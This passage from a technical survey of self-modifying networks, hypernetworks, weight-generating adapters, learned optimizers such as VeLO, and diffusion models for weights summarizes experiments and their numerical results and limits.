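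Merging the slow and fast weights into one matrix neither improved the results nor hurt them much. On photographs, the merged network used 3.6 million trained weights, compared with DeltaNet's 5.5 million. On a third set of images, the self-referential network reached 44.5 percent accuracy, far behind the 56.1 percent of TADAM, a method designed for few-shot learning that used a larger image-processing network. An earlier draft reported 57.1 percent for the self-referential network, but Irie and colleagues traced that score to a bug in how they shuffled the test data.

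A second experiment tested for the ability that the design is supposed to add, using the stream from the previous section that switches from characters to photographs. Over all the photographs, the self-referential network got 53.3 percent right and DeltaNet 50.4 percent. Irie and colleagues take this as a sign of rapid adaptation. But when they reversed the order, the self-referential network scored 53.5 percent on photographs with no earlier task to learn from. If the characters had taught it a better way to learn, it should have done better on photographs when they came second. It did score slightly higher on characters when they came second, at 92.9 percent against 92.3 percent when they came first. That is weak evidence that the earlier task helped, since results on these tasks vary a lot between training runs. In many configurations, the networks never did better than guessing.

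The third experiment used ProcGen, a set of video games whose levels a program generates, so that researchers can test an agent on levels it has never seen. Irie and colleagues trained each agent on six games at once, with 200 levels per game, and tested it on 600 others. They chose games that don't require memory to isolate the effect of self-modification. The table gives scores combined across the games on a common scale.

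| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 22.5 | 16.4 |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 28.3 | 15.7 |
| Self-referential layer with self-modification removed | 27.0 | 15.3 |
| Self-referential layer that discards its changes at fixed intervals | 28.5 | 16.1 |
| DeltaNet | 35.0 | 18.6 |
| Self-referential layer | 34.6 | 20.0 |

Self-modification clearly helped. Removing it lowered the agent's score on new levels by almost a quarter, and discarding the changes at fixed intervals within each game lowered it by about a fifth. DeltaNet, whose slow weights are fixed, scored within 1.4 points of the self-modifying agent on new levels, a gap smaller than the spread of about 1.8 across runs and level sets. Most of the benefit came from two games, Bigfish and Starpilot. In Bigfish, the self-modifying agent scored 9.0 on new levels and the same agent without self-modification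 scored 4.7, but an agent without self-modification that trained on Bigfish alone scored 15.8. The extra computation slowed the self-modifying agent to 1,700 game steps per second, compared with 2,300 for DeltaNet and 3,500 for the agent with no memory.

### Variable sharing, and what self-reference adds

A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights but only 2,000 activations, so each activation has to influence many weights if the network is to change all of them at every step. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, call this reuse variable sharing and show that every network that updates all its own variables needs it. Such a network must compute as many new values as it has old ones. If one new value depends on two old ones, too few old values are left for the other new values unless some are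 reused. Without reuse, each variable could therefore depend only on its own past.

Outer products are one form of variable sharing. In the small layer above, the two entries of the key and the six entries of v − v̄ produce twelve weight changes, so each entry contributes to more than one change. The 1993 network shares the address outputs and Δ among all its connections. Sharing limits what one step can do, since an outer product can only make a rank-1 change. Adjusting a million weights independently would take many steps.

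Kirsch and Schmidhuber also show that self-reference adds nothing to what a network can compute. A large enough ordinary network with a memory can store any self-referential network's weights there, use them to compute the next output and the next set of weights, and then store the new weights. It produces the same outputs for every input sequence without changing its own weights. A self-referential design might still be easier to train, but if gradient descent sets the starting values in both cases, neither network can represent anything that the other can't.

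### Giving better versions more running time

According to Kirsch and Schmidhuber, self-reference matters when no outside procedure sets the weights. Without one, an ordinary network would keep its random starting weights, whereas a self-referential network can replace all of its own. Their method, fitness monotonic execution, uses no gradient descent. It starts with one randomly initialized network, built from three layers much like those of Irie and colleagues. The network runs on a task for 1,000 steps while rewriting its weights, and the method saves the result as a new version. The method sorts saved versions into 100 bands by average reward and keeps the 100 most recent in each. It then picks a saved version to run next, drawing from the better bands exponentially more often, and repeats the process.

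Kirsch and Schmidhuber first tested their method on a two-armed bandit, where one option always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, the method found a network that always chose the rewarded option. Hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result, did just as well.

The next task was Cartpole, in which the network moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Self-modification improved faster than hill climbing, even though the researchers had tuned the size of hill climbing's noise, and it found a network that balanced the pole for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggest that the method selected networks that were good at modifying themselves as well as at balancing the pole. That would be compounding, but the comparison can't establish it. Self-modification changes the weights through outer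 products, which gives its changes a structure that hill climbing's lack. This structure alone might explain the faster progress, even if the network's way of changing itself never improved.

In the last experiment, the two options of the bandit swapped places at random intervals. Networks that received the reward as an input learned to switch options when the reward changed, and networks without that input didn't. Selection alone had therefore produced networks that learn from feedback. The researchers acknowledge that all these tasks are very small, and they leave open whether their method is a simple outer loop. The network proposes changes to itself, but people wrote the rule that determines which changes to build on. They also set the 1,000 steps and designed the layers.

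### The success-story algorithm

Choosing among many saved versions of a system requires running them repeatedly, so a system that can't restart needs another test for accepting changes. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, used a test based on the reward collected after each self-change. Before the system changes anything, it saves the old values on a stack, a list from which the latest entries are removed first. At certain times, it compares the average reward per unit of time since the last marked time with the average since the marked time before that, or since the start if there is none. If the more recent average isn't higher, the system restores the old values saved since the last mark, removes that mark and repeats the comparison using the remaining marks. When a comparison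 succeeds or no marks remain, it marks the current time and continues.

Suppose a system has collected a total reward of 10 by time 100, marks that time, and then makes change A. By time 200 the total is 30. The rate since time 100 is 20/100 = 0.20 and the rate since the start is 30/200 = 0.15, so the system keeps A. It marks time 200 and makes change B. By time 300 the total is only 40.

| Period up to time 300 | Reward | Rate |
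|---|---|---|
| Since time 200 (after B) | 10 | 0.10 |
| Since time 100 (after A) | 30 | 0.15 |
| Since the start | 40 | 0.133 |

The rate since B is lower than the rate since A, so the algorithm undoes B. The rate since A is higher than the rate since the start, so A stays. The algorithm can still undo any surviving change later. If the system collected only 5 more by time 500, the rate since A (time 100) would fall to 0.0875, below the 0.09 since the start, and the algorithm would undo A too.

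Time spent learning is included in the measurement, so a change that takes a lot of computation must lead to enough extra reward to make up for that time. An early change also gets credit for later changes it made possible, because all reward since then counts. The test therefore accounts for the long-term effect of learning on later learning, unlike gradient descent on a single task or a score taken straight after the change. But the evidence for each change is a single stretch of history. If the tasks happen to get harder after a good change, the algorithm may remove it, and if they get easier, it may keep a useless one. A rising reward rate, like a rising score, is not evidence that improvements compound.

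Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the success-story algorithm on systems that were not neural networks. Each had a table of probabilities for choosing instructions, and the instructions it drew formed its program. In one experiment, an agent had to reach up to seven goals in a maze, with harder goals added over time. A hand-written rule raised the probability of the instructions in each successful program. Over a whole run, this system needed 1.82 million steps, and adding the algorithm cut that to 873,000. The algorithm undid about 94 percent of the changes to the table. After the agent had learned to reach the fifth goal, for instance, the table was too strongly biased towards the shortest program for that goal, and undoing some of the changes made the sixth goal easier to find.

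The maze system could not alter its own learning rule. In another experiment, the table included an instruction that raised probabilities in the table, so the system could write and run its own learning procedures. A second instruction ended a series of self-modifications and set how many more rewards the system would collect before the next test of whether to keep its changes. Schmidhuber and colleagues gave it five functions to compute, from x + y to the eighth power of x + y − z, and moved to harder ones as it improved. It learned the last function after about 100 million trials, while random search would have needed about 10¹⁷. The final program computes x + y − z in two instructions and then squares the result three times.

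It is hard to tell how much of that speed came from self-modification. The tasks grew harder in small steps, each building on the one before, and Schmidhuber and colleagues credit this gradual shift with making the last function learnable. They compared the system with random search on the hardest function, but not with a fixed learning rule on the same series of tasks. The system did alter its own learning, running the self-modifying instruction much more often soon after the start and less often near the end, when nothing was left to learn.

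In a third test, two agents had to find keys and open doors for each other before either could reach a goal. At first, an agent reached the goal once in about 300,000 instruction cycles. Within 130,000 trials, the average length of a trial fell by a factor of 60.

*Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) still described the algorithm as "a very simple but general method waiting to be re-discovered". The algorithm does not guarantee how fast a system will improve. It also needs what Schmidhuber and colleagues call a friendly environment, in which some changes lead to lasting gains. If reward declines whatever the system does, the algorithm eventually undoes every change. The Gödel machine, by contrast, requires a proof before it makes a change.

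### Why improvement did not continue

Self-reference lets a network change any of its weights but gives it no information about which changes would help. In the experiments, that information came from procedures people had written, namely gradient descent, the rule for choosing versions and the reward-rate check. Each procedure can encourage only the kinds of change it detects. When Irie and colleagues trained their game-playing agents, gradient descent could trace the effect of a weight change over at most 50 steps. A change that made an agent a better learner thousands of steps later would not have directly affected its training.

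Resets also kept gains from building up. Irie and colleagues reset the weights to W₀ after each game, so improvements could build on one another only within a game. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's system kept its changes from one run to the next, and the success-story systems never reset, but both were limited by small tasks. A two-armed bandit has one right answer, and once the function-learning system could compute the last function, it had nothing more to gain from self-modification.

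Most self-changes also fail to last. At the end of the function-learning experiment, about 200 of some 500,000 changes were still in effect. Some of the others had helped with earlier tasks but later got in the way. At the start, though, the system must propose changes nearly at random, so it spends most of its time on changes that it will have to undo. As the tasks get harder, fewer changes help and each takes longer to evaluate. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* makes a related criticism of earlier methods that used experience from previous tasks to adjust a program search. It calls them heuristic and "prone to overfitting", and therefore proposes a different way to reuse old solutions.

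A self-change can also damage the part that makes further changes. Suppose the second column of the small layer above had held the query (1, 0) instead of (0, 1). The same update would have left the first column with (0.5, 0.5) as both key and query. The next time the input (1, 0) arrived, the two reads would have matched, so their difference would have been zero and the layer would have written nothing. It would have stopped learning from that input until another input changed the column. Gradient descent on W₀ steers a layer away from such states on the sequences it trains on, but not necessarily on longer or different ones. Irie and colleagues note more generally that nothing guarantees that the self-modifications will preserve the objective for which they trained the network.

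Self-reference also makes compounding harder to measure. The test in the first section gives an old and a new improver the same starting point, but in these networks the same weights do the task and produce the changes, so researchers can't swap the improver and keep the starting point. They could instead give an early and a late version of a network the same budget and a task that neither has seen, and compare how fast each learns. The experiment with reversed image streams comes closest to this, and it showed almost no effect. Irie and colleagues left it to future work to design tasks that specifically measure the ability to self-improve.

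## Hypernetworks: networks that output the weights of other networks

In a hypernetwork, a generator network outputs weights, and a separate target network uses them to do the task. A self-referential network does both jobs with one set of weights. The generator's own weights stay the same while it outputs the target's weights, so it can't damage itself in the process.

Researchers have mainly hoped that hypernetworks would reduce the need to train each new network separately. Gradient descent takes thousands of steps per network, whereas a trained hypernetwork could produce the weights in one. This is called amortization, because the computation used to train the hypernetwork is spread over its many later uses.

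### Training one network through another

Ha, Dai and Le (2016), in *HyperNetworks*, trained a generator network together with its target network. The generator takes an embedding, a short list of numbers that represents one layer of the target, and outputs that layer's weights. The target performs its task with the generated weights, and gradient descent updates the generator's parameters and the embedding by backpropagating the loss through those weights, so training needs no examples of correct weights.

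A generator could store the two-by-two matrix from the first section, with the rows (2, −1) and (0, 3), as a pattern and multiply all four numbers by an embedding z, which starts at 1. For the input (1, 2) and the right answer (1, 5), the slopes for the four weights were −2, −4, 2 and 4. Raising z changes each weight in proportion to its entry in the pattern, so the slope for z is 2×(−2) + (−1)×(−4) + 0×2 + 3×4 = 12. Lowering z to 0.95 changes the output from (0, 6) to (0, 5.7) and cuts the loss from 2 to 1.49. But no value of z can correct the first output, because the top row of the pattern gives 0 for this input. The loss can't fall below 1 unless training also changes the pattern.

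Ha and colleagues' static hypernetwork works the same way, with more numbers. In a test on handwritten digits, it produced a layer of 12,544 weights from an embedding of four numbers. The layer's weights form 16 slices of 784. For each slice, the generator turns the embedding into four new numbers, and a matrix shared by all the slices turns those into 784 weights. Because of this sharing, the generator has 4,240 numbers, about a third as many as the layer it produces. The network with the generated layer got 99.24 percent of the test digits right, compared with 99.28 percent for ordinary training.

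The next test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. One generator produced the weights for 36 layers of an image network, which cut the number of trained weights from 2.236 million to 0.148 million but raised the error rate from 5.66 to 7.23 percent. Ha and colleagues suggest that the layers need different kinds of filters and that a shared generator makes the filters too similar. The image network still computes with all of its generated weights, so the method saves storage but doesn't make the network faster.

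In a dynamic hypernetwork, the generator runs alongside the target network and adjusts the target's weights at every step, which makes them fast weights. Generating whole matrices this way would take too much memory, so the generator only scales the rows of a trained matrix. For example, scales of 0.5 and 2 would turn a matrix with rows (2, −1) and (0, 3) into one with rows (1, −0.5) and (0, 6). A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix then needs 1,000 scales per step instead of a million new weights, but the generator can't change the ratio between two weights in the same row.

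Ha and colleagues used a small recurrent network to control a larger one, an LSTM, and trained the pair to predict the next character of a text. The pair scored 1.265 bits per character (lower is better), compared with 1.312 for the LSTM alone and 1.306 for an LSTM with more weights than the pair. An LSTM with layer normalization, a fixed formula that rescales activations, scored 1.267 without the small network. Using both gave 1.250, so the small network had learned something that the formula didn't provide. In English-to-French translation, adding the small network to a large Google system raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 38.95 to 40.03. Transformers have since replaced LSTMs in most language models, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

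### Predicting weights for unseen architectures

Each of these generators produced weights for a single architecture (one arrangement of layers and operations). A graph hypernetwork takes the architecture as its input, so it can produce weights for architectures it was not trained on. Knyazev, Drozdzal and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter Prediction for Unseen Deep Architectures*, trained one on a million architectures, hoping it would lead to a more efficient way to train networks.

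The generator receives a graph in which each node is an operation and each edge shows where the operation's output goes. Each node starts with a list of numbers that encodes the type of operation and the shape of its weights. The generator updates each node's list using its neighbours' lists, working forwards and backwards along the edges. Finally, it turns each list into a block of weights, which it cuts or copies to fit the layer.

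In each training step, the generator produces weights for eight architectures, the resulting networks classify a batch of images, and gradient descent uses their average loss to update the generator. Knyazev and colleagues didn't need any trained networks as examples. Collecting them would have taken too much computing time, since the method might need thousands of networks and training just one can take several days on a graphics processor.

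On CIFAR-10, 500 networks that the generator had not seen in training classified 66.9 percent of images correctly on average with generated weights. The generator took less than a second per network. Ordinary training reached 69.2 percent after five epochs, or passes through the training images, and 88.5 percent after 50. The generator did worse on architectures that were less like those in its training set. ResNet-50, a standard image network much larger than any in that set, scored 58.6 percent with generated weights, compared with 93.5 percent after 50 epochs of ordinary training. A vision transformer, a type that was rare in the training set, scored 11.4 percent, barely above the 10 percent expected from guessing.

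ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of photographs, was much harder. The right class was among a network's top five guesses for 27.2 percent of images on average, about the same as after 5,000 steps of ordinary training. The figure for ResNet-50 was 5.3 percent, compared with 92.9 percent after 100 epochs of training.

One weakness of this design is that the generator's output block covers only 64 by 64 channels. A layer with 256 by 256 channels therefore gets 16 copies of the same block, which gives groups of units identical weights, so the units in each group compute the same thing.

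In *Can We Scale Transformers to Predict Parameters of Diverse ImageNet Models?*, Knyazev, Hwang and Lacoste-Julien (2023) enlarged the generator from 2.3 million weights to 654 million. They also replaced the step-by-step passing of information with attention, which updates all the nodes at once. Their test set included 74 architectures from PyTorch, a widely used software library. The ten that did best with generated weights averaged 11.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet, while the library's fully trained versions averaged 84.2 percent.

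The generated weights were much more useful as a starting point. After one epoch of further training, the ten best networks reached 40.3 percent, compared with 25.9 percent for networks that started from random weights. The generated start was ahead after one epoch for 55 of the 74 networks. But most of the advantage disappeared with longer training, as the results for ResNet-50 show.

| Epochs of training | ResNet-50, random start | ResNet-50, generated start |
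|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6% | 35.0% |
| 45 | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| 90 | 76.0% | 76.2% |

The generator also takes longer to train than any one network it helps. A version with 215 million weights took 4.7 days on four processors, while fully training a ResNet-50 takes 0.4 days on the same hardware. Knyazev and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because they train the generator once and give it away. *LoGAH* (2024) applies the approach to transformers. It trains its generator on small transformers and uses it to predict the weights of larger ones.

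The 2023 results also suggest why the predictions fall short. The researchers compared large weight matrices of the same shape from different networks, using a distance that is 0 when two matrices point in the same direction. The average distance was 0.895 for trained matrices but only 0.095 for generated ones. The generator had learned what good weights look like in general but adapted them only slightly to each network.

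### Writing adapters from text

Most recent generators produce low-rank adapters for a frozen language model instead of complete networks. This leaves fewer numbers to generate, and the language model already works well without the adapters. In *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021), an early example, researchers trained a language model on many tasks, each with a written description, and then trained a hypernetwork to turn a description into small extra modules for that model.

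Charakorn and colleagues' Text-to-LoRA (2025) produces low-rank adapters. As *PRISP* (2026) summarizes it, the generator H takes a task description t and outputs the two thin matrices for each of L layers, without any gradient steps on the new task:

{(A₁, B₁), …, (A_L, B_L)} = H(t)

Text-to-LoRA learns by reconstructing adapters produced by ordinary training, according to *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026). Drag-and-Drop LLMs (2025) also generates adapters from text. Doc-to-LoRA (Charakorn and colleagues, 2026) takes a document instead of a task description, so that the model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. According to *vSFT* (2026), a practical advantage of all such systems is that people can store and edit an adapter as text and generate the weights only when they need them. vSFT uses a generator to update an agent's adapter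 repeatedly in response to a supervisor's written feedback.

Zhang and colleagues designed Program-as-Weights for small text functions that are easy to describe but hard to program, such as deciding whether an email is urgent. A user writes a specification, and a "compiler" turns it into an adapter. An "interpreter", a frozen language model with 0.6 billion weights, then uses the adapter to run the function on the user's own computer. The compiler uses two models with 4 billion weights each. The first, an ordinary language model, rewrites the specification as a clear description with a few examples, and this text becomes part of the interpreter's prompt. The second reads the specification and the rewritten version and produces the adapter.

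The second model condenses what it has read into a single vector, which a small network turns into mixing weights. The system stores 64 pairs of thin matrices for each of seven kinds of weight matrix in the interpreter and blends them to build every adapter. An adapter contains about 38.5 million numbers, but because the interpreter has 28 layers, only 28 × 7 × 64 × 2 = 25,088 mixing weights determine them. Zhang and colleagues tried several more flexible designs, and all of them did worse. Doubling the number of stored pairs raised accuracy only from 62.23 to 62.27 percent.

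They trained the compiler on 10 million examples written by GPT-5.2, each with a specification, an input and the right output. The loss passed back through the frozen interpreter to the compiler, as in Ha and colleagues' method. Training took about 72 hours on three processors. The table shows how often each system gave exactly the right output for specifications outside the training data. The two fine-tuned models learned from the same examples as the compiler, but each used a single set of weights for every task.

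| System | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| 0.6-billion-weight model, prompt only | 9.8% |
| Same model with one trained adapter for all tasks | 52.1% |
| Same model, fully fine-tuned on all tasks | 58.4% |
| Same model with generated adapters | 73.8% |
| 32-billion-weight model, prompt only | 68.7% |

Generated adapters did much better than a single set of weights for all the tasks, and they let a small model beat one 50 times its size. But GPT-5.2 had written the test questions as well as the training data. The system's lead disappeared on 1,618 specifications from users of the public demo, where it got 50.7 percent and the 32-billion-weight model got 51.9 percent. Exact matching understates both scores because it rejects correct answers with different formatting.

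The whole process took 2.33 seconds per function on the researchers' server, including 0.15 seconds to produce the adapter. This speed is the main attraction. However, the comparison with shared fine-tuning doesn't show whether a generated adapter is as good as one trained for the particular function.

*Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) tested this. Larger models write a few thousand examples of the function from its specification, and 100 steps of gradient descent on those examples refine the generated adapter. On specifications for which the original compiler had produced no exact matches, another language model judged 22.4 percent of the adapter's answers correct in meaning before training and 83.6 percent after. The time per function rose from 3.5 to 50.9 seconds. The gap would probably be smaller on typical specifications, because the researchers chose ones on which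 the generator had failed, but the result shows that training can fix many functions that generation gets wrong.

### How much a short description can specify

A generator with fixed weights and no randomness always gives the same output for the same input. An input of k bits can take 2ᵏ different values, so the generator can produce at most 2ᵏ networks, however large it is. In Ha and colleagues' test on digits, for example, the input was an embedding of four 32-bit numbers, or 128 bits, so their trained generator could produce at most 2¹²⁸ versions of the layer. The layer has 12,544 weights, or 401,408 bits, so 2⁴⁰¹⁴⁰⁸ versions are possible. A larger generator could produce a better set of layers from the same embeddings, but still at most 2¹²⁸ of them.

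This limit is usually less severe than it sounds. The specifications in Zhang and colleagues' test average about 5,800 bits, and an adapter file takes up about 184 million, so the specifications can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible files. But almost all of those files would be useless, and 5,800 bits still allow 2⁵⁸⁰⁰ different specifications.

The limit matters when a task depends on facts that nobody could infer from the description. A random ten-digit phone number carries about 33 bits, so a description of 5,800 bits can specify at most about 175 of them. A generator can't produce an adapter that stores 1,000 people's phone numbers unless the numbers are in the description or the generator learned them in training. Doc-to-LoRA partly avoids this problem because its description is a whole document.

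Ordinary training has the same limit, since a dataset of k bits can lead to at most 2ᵏ networks if the starting weights and the procedure are fixed. Training can put more new information into a network only because datasets are usually much longer than descriptions.

The results from Deng and colleagues show that the length of the description isn't always the problem. In their system, the larger models write the training examples from the same specification that the generator reads. The specification still determines the final adapter, apart from random choices in writing the examples, yet accuracy rose from 22.4 to 83.6 percent. Either the specification contained enough information or the larger models could supply what was missing, but the generator failed to turn the specification into good weights.

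A generator learns to turn descriptions into weights only from its training tasks, and it cannot check its output on a new task. Gradient descent measures the error on the new task at every step, so it can correct a poor start. This explains why the graph hypernetwork did so badly on vision transformers, which ordinary training handled without special difficulty. Training the generator on more varied tasks should help, but only if some of them resemble the new task.

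### Whether generation could replace training

The experiments that compare generated weights with weights trained for the same purpose all favour training, by a wide margin.

| Test | Generated weights | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen image networks on CIFAR-10 (2021) | 66.9% | 88.5% |
| Ten PyTorch networks on ImageNet (2023) | 11.5% | 84.2% |
| Text functions that the generator found hard (2026) | 22.4% | 83.6% |

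The rows use different measures, so they don't show whether generators have improved over time. The gap may well be smaller for easy functions, where a few seconds of generation could be enough. Larger generators did better in the 2023 experiments, and that trend may continue. But the two most direct tests, on ResNet-50 and on the text functions, both suggest using the generator for a quick first version and gradient descent to improve it when accuracy matters.

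Amortization also saves computation overall only if people use the generator often enough. Training the compiler for Program-as-Weights took about 216 processor-hours, or 778,000 seconds. Generating an adapter takes about 47 seconds less than training one by Deng and colleagues' method. If those 47 seconds were all processor time, the compiler would need to produce more than 16,000 adapters to make up for its training, without counting the resources used to produce the 10 million examples. Users of the public demo had created 5,287 programs when Zhang and colleagues evaluated it. A popular service could easily produce enough adapters, but a specialized generator might never do so.

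None of these systems improves its own generator. In Program-as-Weights, the compiler writes adapters for the 0.6-billion-weight interpreter, and these adapters don't change the compiler. Zhang and colleagues note that replacing the interpreter with a different model requires retraining the compiler, because the compiler has learned which adapters suit the original model. A generator that modified its own weights would have the same problem. Each large change would make what it had learned about the model less accurate, so it would need more training before the next change.

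### Networks that output their own weights

A quine is a computer program that prints its own source code. In *Neural Network Quine* (2018), Chang and Lipson trained neural networks to output their own weights, so the generator and target were the same network. A network can't output all of its weights at once. As *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) explains, each output needs at least one weight of its own, so adding outputs also adds weights to report. Neural quines instead take an input that specifies one weight, much like an address in Schmidhuber's 1993 network, and output that weight's value. Repeating this for every weight produces a complete copy.

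Each step of gradient descent changes the weights that the network is learning to output, so the training target moves. A network can also copy itself perfectly without being useful, since a network whose weights are all zero outputs zero for every address. Chang and Lipson trained an auxiliary quine, which had to classify images as well as output its own weights, and found that improving at one task tended to make it worse at the other.

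A perfect quine wouldn't improve itself, because its successor would be identical to it. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* notes that a network trained only to reproduce its weights can't evolve on its own. Copying errors could introduce differences, but something outside the network would have to test the copies and keep the better ones.

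## Learned optimizers: networks that compute weight updates

The generators in the previous section produce all of a network's weights at once, and gradient descent usually has to improve the result. A learned optimizer still changes the weights step by step, but a small network computes each change. That small network could also train the next version of itself, so learned optimizers offer a direct way to test whether improvements compound. Researchers at Google reported such experiments in 2020, 2021 and 2022.

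### The update rule and the meta-loss

Where gradient descent subtracts the slope times the learning rate, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, subtract the output of a more general function U:

w_{t+1} = w_t − U(g_t, h_t; θ)

Here w_t are the weights of the network being trained after t steps, g_t are their slopes, and h_t is anything else the optimizer tracks, such as averages of earlier slopes. The optimizer's own weights are θ. If U is 0.05 × g, the update is the gradient descent from the first section, whose only adjustable number is the 0.05. Adam adds running averages of the slopes and of their squares. A learned optimizer has thousands of adjustable numbers or more, so it can express many more rules, but a good one is harder to find.

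The optimizer network can be tiny because it handles one weight at a time. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) uses one simple design as a baseline. This network takes in 39 numbers about a weight, including its slope, its current value and averages of its slopes over several time spans, and outputs the direction and size of the change. It has only about 2,400 weights and uses the same ones to update every weight in the target network, so it can train a network of any size.

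The outer loop needs a measure of how well an optimizer trains, called the meta-loss. A common version runs the optimizer for N steps on each of many tasks and averages the loss ℓ over the whole run:

L(θ) = average over tasks of (1/N) × (ℓ_1(w_1) + ℓ_2(w_2) + … + ℓ_N(w_N))

Another version counts only the loss at the end, ℓ_N(w_N). Metz and colleagues used it for VeLO and found that it led to lower final losses, although the optimizer sometimes stalls or even raises the loss partway through a run. In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026) measure the loss on held-out data instead. They add up its change since the start, as a fraction of the starting value, so that tasks with large losses don't dominate. With all these versions, testing whether a change to θ helps takes at least part of a training run, and the outer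 loop makes many thousands of these changes.

### Gradients through a long training run

In 2016, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained an LSTM to act as an optimizer. They used gradient descent on the meta-loss, tracing the effect of the LSTM's weights θ through every step of the inner training run. According to Huang and colleagues, the LSTM reached a lower loss than plain gradient descent or Adam on small problems. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* that this method works only for short runs, and that the 2016 runs lasted 20 steps. Ordinary training takes at least thousands of steps.

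The two-by-two matrix from the first section illustrates the problem. For the input (1, 2), each gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies both errors by 1 − 10η, so the loss after N steps is 2(1 − 10η)²ᴺ. If η is the optimizer's only weight, this is also the meta-loss, and its slope is −40N(1 − 10η)²ᴺ⁻¹. The table gives the meta-loss and its slope for 20 steps.

| Learning rate | Loss after 20 steps | Slope of that loss |
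|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.03 | 13 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 800 |
| 0.21 | 91 | 33,000 |
| 0.30 | 2.2 trillion | 440 trillion |

The slope at 0.19 barely indicates the cliff just beyond it. An outer step that makes reasonable progress at 0.19 would be far too large at 0.21, and longer runs make the cliff steeper. A learned optimizer has many weights and trains networks that are much less predictable than this one, so the outer loop repeatedly encounters such cliffs.

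Shortening the runs avoids the problem but introduces another. An optimizer that has trained only on short runs may favour changes that pay off at once, because the settings that minimize a short run's loss need not be the best for a long one. Metz and colleagues therefore used evolution strategies, which don't trace slopes through the run at all. The method nudges θ by a small random amount ε, trains once with θ + ε and once with θ − ε, and compares the results:

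slope ≈ average of ε × (L(θ + ε) − L(θ − ε)) / 2σ²

The number σ sets the typical size of the nudges. In the example, a nudge of 0.02 around 0.19 compares the losses at 0.21 and 0.17, which are 91 and almost 0. Dividing their difference by 0.04, the distance between the points, gives about 2,300 instead of 13, so the estimate reflects the cliff. However, the estimates are noisy, and each one takes two training runs. A refinement called persistent evolution strategies updates θ after each segment of a run, for example every 50 steps, and keeps a running total of the nudges so that the estimate still reflects the whole run.

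Even with a good estimate, errors build up. Huang and colleagues describe the state of a network late in training as the ideal state plus the accumulated effect of every earlier mistake. A slightly wrong update at step 50 changes the gradients that the optimizer receives at step 51, and after thousands of steps the optimizer may receive inputs unlike any in its training.

### VeLO and the problem of transfer

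Training an optimizer takes far more computation than a single task does, so a learned optimizer is of little use unless it also works on new tasks, preferably larger ones. In 2020, Metz and colleagues trained an optimizer on about 6,000 small tasks, including image classifiers, language models and simple mathematical functions, and found that training on more tasks improved results on unseen ones. The training took about 5,000 CPU-years. On 100 unseen tasks of the same kinds, the learned optimizer's average loss on a common scale was 0.113. Adam averaged 0.152 even with the best of 14 learning rates for each task, but choosing among ten ready-made settings of a related hand-written optimizer gave 0.086. The learned optimizer scored 0.077 on tasks from its own training set, so it performed worse on new tasks even when they were similar. It also did slightly worse than tuned hand-written rules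 on a 35-layer image network.

VeLO, the 2022 successor, used about a hundred times more computation. Meta-training took 4,000 TPU-months (TPUs are Google's AI chips), with 1,000 to 4,000 chips running for about four weeks. For each weight matrix in the target network, an LSTM reads summary information such as the average size of the slopes, the current loss and the fraction of training completed. It then outputs the weights of a tiny network with four units per layer, which makes VeLO a hypernetwork too. The tiny network computes the change for each weight in the matrix. The LSTM requires more computation, but it runs only once per matrix, while the tiny network runs for every weight.

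Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 tasks that a single chip could train in under an hour. They counted how many steps Adam, with a tuned learning rate, needed to reach the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000 steps without any tuning for the task. Adam needed more steps on every task, over four times as many on about half of them and over sixteen times as many on 14 percent. These counts somewhat overstate VeLO's advantage, because each of its steps takes more computation than Adam's. VeLO also needs about twice as much memory. Metz and colleagues report that it becomes unreliable after 200,000 steps and sometimes does badly on kinds of training that weren't part of its own, such as reinforcement learning.

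An independent test was much less favourable. Rezk and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, ran VeLO on the optimizer benchmark of MLCommons, an industry consortium. They found that it did not reduce the training loss faster than competing optimizers and did not necessarily find better solutions. They also dispute that it needs no tuning. The user has to state in advance how many steps the run will last, and VeLO uses this number to estimate how much training remains. The disagreement isn't simply about the choice of tasks, since Metz and colleagues had claimed that VeLO transferred to the MLCommons problems too. I would expect an outside test to be the better guide for a prospective user,

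## Diffusion models that generate network weights

Since 2022, several groups have trained generative models on collections of saved neural networks. They treat each checkpoint as a long list of weights, and the trained model can generate new lists. Most of these systems use diffusion, the method behind many image generators, or a closely related method.

### Learning to remove noise

A diffusion model learns by repairing damaged examples. The training procedure takes an example x₀, draws a list ε of random numbers of the same length, and mixes the two:

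x_t = √a_t x₀ + √(1 − a_t) ε

The number a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t rises, so the example disappears into the noise. The two-by-two matrix from the first section, written as a list, is (2, −1, 0, 3). With a_t at 0.64 and the noise (1, 0.5, −1, 0), the mixture is (2.2, −0.5, −0.6, 2.4). A network receives the mixture and the step number and learns to predict the noise or the clean example. Generation starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise until a clean list remains. Flow matching, a variant used in several newer weight generators, mixes the example and the noise along a straight line and learns the direction from the noise to the example.

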